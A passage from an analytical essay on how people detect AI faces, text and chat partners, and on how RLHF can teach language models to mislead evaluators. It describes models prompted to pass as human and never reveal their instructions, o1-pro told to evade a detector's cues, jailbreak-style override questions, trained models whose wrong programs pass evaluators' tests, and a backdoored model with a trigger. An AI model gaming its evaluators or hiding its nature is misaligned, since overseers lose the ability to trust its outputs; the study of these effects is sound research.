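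| Ordinary participants | Two faces | −0.32 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers | One face | +0.02 | +0.74 |
| Super-recognisers | Two faces | +0.18 | +0.58 |

Untrained ordinary participants were reliably misled in both tasks. Training brought them up to chance, so they stopped making the error but did not learn to detect artificial faces. Super-recognisers started at about chance, and training took them clearly above it. They gained about as much as ordinary participants, and Gray and colleagues infer that they had been using something other than the faults taught in training, since otherwise training would have helped them less.

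Gray and colleagues recruited new people for the trained version instead of randomly dividing one group, so the trained and untrained participants may have differed in other ways. Trained participants were also slower. Ordinary participants judging one face at a time took about 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, so some of the benefit may come from looking more carefully.

Other attempts to train people with artificial faces have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues cite a gain of about ten points in Nightingale and Farid's original study. They also cite a later study by Bray and colleagues, in which three kinds of training produced about 60% accuracy, against 51% without training, but the difference was not significant. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, trained people scored 2.8 percentage points higher than untrained ones. They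 got better at spotting artificial faces but worse at recognising real ones, so much of the training's effect may have been to make them readier to call any face artificial. Gray and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring d′.

### When the machine changes its style

All of these gains depend on how particular machines behave. Engineers want to remove the faults that Gray and colleagues taught people to find, so a judge who has learned to read a cue correctly can be misled again if the machine changes.

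The slang example from the typed conversations shows how much accuracy could change. Suppose again that the machine always uses slang and 54% of people do. A judge who takes slang as a sign of a person is right 27% of the time. If enough feedback teaches the judge to take it as a sign of a machine, that rises to 73%. But if whoever runs the machine then tells it to avoid slang altogether, the same judge will be right only 23% of the time. Feedback would probably also have helped the Finnish judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a person, but only while the machine kept writing that way.

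Russell and colleagues tested something close to this. They paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would escape a detector following it. Annotator 3 caught none of the 30 resulting articles. The other four caught between 87% and 100%, although one of them also mislabeled 23% of the human articles as AI. The majority vote correctly classified all 60 articles, human and AI. The model's articles still contained some signs of AI writing, such as giving people titles like "Dr." more often than human journalists did.

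The experts stayed accurate as a group because they relied on different cues. One paid attention to the names in an article, another to whether the quotations sounded natural, and another to the level of detail. Instructing the AI to avoid one cue will mislead whoever depends on it, but avoiding all of them is harder. Judges in a Turing test have no group to correct them, and a few lines of chat contain no quotations and little structure.

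But a live judge can also ask questions designed to expose a machine, whatever its writing style. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness reacted, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Jones and Bergen suggest teaching people these methods, but it is uncertain how much this would help, because few judges used them and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The persona prompt also told the model never to reveal its instructions or admit to being an AI, and a developer who learned which strange questions judges ask could prepare the model for those too.

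## Why a misled detector differs from a blind one

Training, feedback and shrewd questions are all meant to improve the judge. A website that has only ordinary judges could more cheaply ask several people instead of one, or act only on verdicts that judges feel sure of. Both methods help when judges are better than chance, but they don't help when judges are blind and can make the results worse when judges are misled.

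### Asking more judges

Suppose five people judge the same game without consulting each other, and the majority decides. If each person is right with probability *p*, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

majority right = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The table applies the same reasoning to panels of several sizes, using the judges' accuracy in the five-minute three-party test.

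| Judges on the panel | Against GPT-4.5 with persona | Blind judges | Against ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 18% | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 50% | 92% |
| 9 | 7% | 50% | 97% |

The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Adding voters improves a majority's decision if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and worsens it if each is more likely to be wrong.

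These figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently, but judges who share a heuristic tend to be wrong about the same games. In the earlier example, the machine always uses slang, 54% of people do, and every judge picks whoever uses it as the human. In 46% of games only the machine uses slang, and all five judges are wrong. In the rest both use slang, so the judges guess at random and the majority is right half the time. The panel is therefore right in 27% of games, the same rate as a single judge.

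Real panels probably fall between these extremes. If judges were right 10% of the time in half of the games and 44% of the time in the other half, each judge would still average 27%, but a majority of five would be right about 20% of the time. Judges' shared habits would also reduce a panel's gains against ELIZA.

Each live game in the three-party test had only one judge, so the results can't show how often different judges make the same mistake. Judges of online profiles agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, which suggests their mistakes were nearly independent. Large majorities agreed about some of the artificial faces, so using a panel would change the results less for those faces.

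### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how accuracy changes when a website discards verdicts that judges were unsure of. Suppose a judge is more confident when the two witnesses seem more different. At 27% accuracy, the difference between the judge's impressions of them follows a bell curve centred 0.61 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so large differences mostly favour the wrong witness. The more confident half of the verdicts would be right about 16% of the time, and the most confident tenth only about 6%.

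For blind judges the curve is centred on zero, so their verdicts are right half the time no matter how confident they are. Against ELIZA, keeping only the more confident half of the verdicts would raise accuracy from 77% to about 89%.

People's actual confidence may not follow this pattern. The Czech readers without feedback roughly fit it, but relying on colloquial language did not make the Finnish judges noticeably less sure. Discarding their unsure verdicts would therefore hardly have changed how often that cue misled them.

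A website's operators also can't tell from the verdicts alone whether their judges are misled, because misled judges can be as unanimous and confident as accurate ones. The operators have to test the judges on conversations whose authors are already known.

### What a wrong verdict is worth

Information theory measures how much a verdict reveals, in bits. Saying which of two equally likely witnesses is the person takes one bit. If a judge is right with probability *p*, and errs equally often whichever side of the screen the person is on, each verdict carries

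information = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A verdict provides no information at 50% accuracy and about 0.16 bits at either 27% or 73%, because the formula gives the same result when *p* and 1 − *p* are swapped. If one judge's verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were reversed, they would be right 73% of the time. Reversing the majority verdict of five independent judges would give the right answer about 87% of the time.

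But reversing the judges' verdicts works only against machines that mislead them. Reversed verdicts would have been right only 23% of the time against ELIZA and 36% of the time against GPT-4.5 without the persona. One therefore has to know both the model and its prompt, and whoever runs the model can change the prompt between conversations.

If half of the machines were GPT-4.5 with the persona and half were ELIZA, judges would be right 52% of the time. An observer who saw only that figure might think the judges were nearly blind, but someone who knew which machine was present could follow the verdicts on ELIZA, reverse those on GPT-4.5, and be right 75% of the time. Without that knowledge, reversing every verdict would beat following them all only if more than 54% of the machines were GPT-4.5. Judges were right in 53% of the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed in their five-minute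 studies, so reversing every verdict would have made them less accurate.

Reversal is even less useful to someone who talks to one stranger at a time. Suppose 5 in every 100 strangers are machines that mislead people as much as GPT-4.5 did, and people have no bias towards answering "human" or "machine". They would judge about two-thirds of the machines and a third of the real people to be human. Someone who reversed these verdicts would accuse about 3 machines and 31 people, so nine out of ten accusations would be false.

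### What an imitator gains

If a judge's verdicts don't depend on the conversation, a machine wins half its games whatever it writes, and its operator has no reason to change anything. Judges who score 50% against a good machine usually do respond to the conversation, since they easily reject ELIZA. But a perfect copy of the human witnesses would also win only half its games, so better imitation can't raise a machine's win rate above 50%.

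In the slang example, the machine scores 23 points above 50% because it writes less like the average person and more like the judges' idea of one. When judges are misled like this, someone who wants a machine to win more than half the time has to study the judges' expectations.

Studying judges can be as simple as trying several prompts, counting the wins and keeping the best, without knowing which cue persuaded them. Jones and Bergen chose their persona in much this way for research. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Bergen on people with other motives, such as using bots to get someone's social security number, vote or money.

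Warning judges about a misleading cue is worthwhile even if nobody can offer a better one, because an imitator can't exploit the cue once judges stop relying on it.

An imitator can also benefit from judges' expectations without planning to. Jakesch and colleagues targeted judges' heuristics deliberately, selecting profiles by the verdict judges were predicted to give. But someone who only wants a realistic young character might specify fast typing, missing capitals and abbreviations because many young people write that way. The description could be accurate and still produce the cues that judges trust too much. The Finnish test comes close to this case, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions and its colloquial language still misled judges.

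Jones and Bergen's persona falls somewhere between the two, since it describes a plausible person but was chosen based on judges' verdicts. A tuned persona might use more slang than real people of the same age and background, so comparing their writing could help show how far this one was tuned.

### When people check a model's work

Developers select for approval on a much larger scale when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. If the raters trust a misleading cue, training can lead the model to produce that cue more often.

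Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens, using two models that are small by current standards. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained one version of the first model with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies, and another with a reward model based on human ratings of answers to such questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

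They then sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
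|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved, so most of the increase in approval was undeserved. Blind evaluators would have approved the outputs equally often before and after training, and the developers would have learned nothing from the ratings. Developers relying on the actual evaluators' ratings would have concluded that the models were getting better.

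With the task-specific reward, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to about 41%, below chance. In the other two settings it ended slightly above chance, closer to what a blind detector would score. The 41% is weaker evidence that evaluators were misled than it would be in a three-party test, because they saw one output at a time and may just have tended to approve.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The students seem to have relied on a shortcut, judging programs by a few simple tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests,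 while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the evaluator's first test. On the question task, evaluators were also fully confident in more of the wrong answers after training, although the pay scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt.

The later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how natural this result was. They examined the code and found that the question-answering model usually saw only the beginning of the story, which in about 86–88% of examples did not contain enough to determine the answer. The reward models saw none of the story during training, so they couldn't reward correctness itself, and the question-answering model could only learn to sound convincing.

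Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. The restored text does not explain the whole difference, because the newer model did not exploit the reward even when the stories were cut short again, though it also learned very little. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. Truncation also affected roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if their objections explained most of the programming result.

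In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that training software commonly cuts off long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Some people do check this way, but that doesn't explain why the model itself should lack the story.

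The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces these models, at least for question answering, but not the finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from them. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

### Deceiving a judge and hiding an aim

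None of this requires a model that intends to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model. This result fits a model that simply produces what evaluators approve, although a detector can fail for other reasons.

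Jones tells Dolan that the Turing test "is a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it. But in these games they hid only that they were machines, for no more than fifteen minutes, because their instructions told them to. A model that hid its aims from its developers would first need to have such aims. It would also have to behave consistently across many tasks and evade checks that a judge in a chat can't make, such as a search through records of everything it has done. And it would have to work out what its overseers look for without a persona prompt, which GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did poorly when they had only the minimal prompt.
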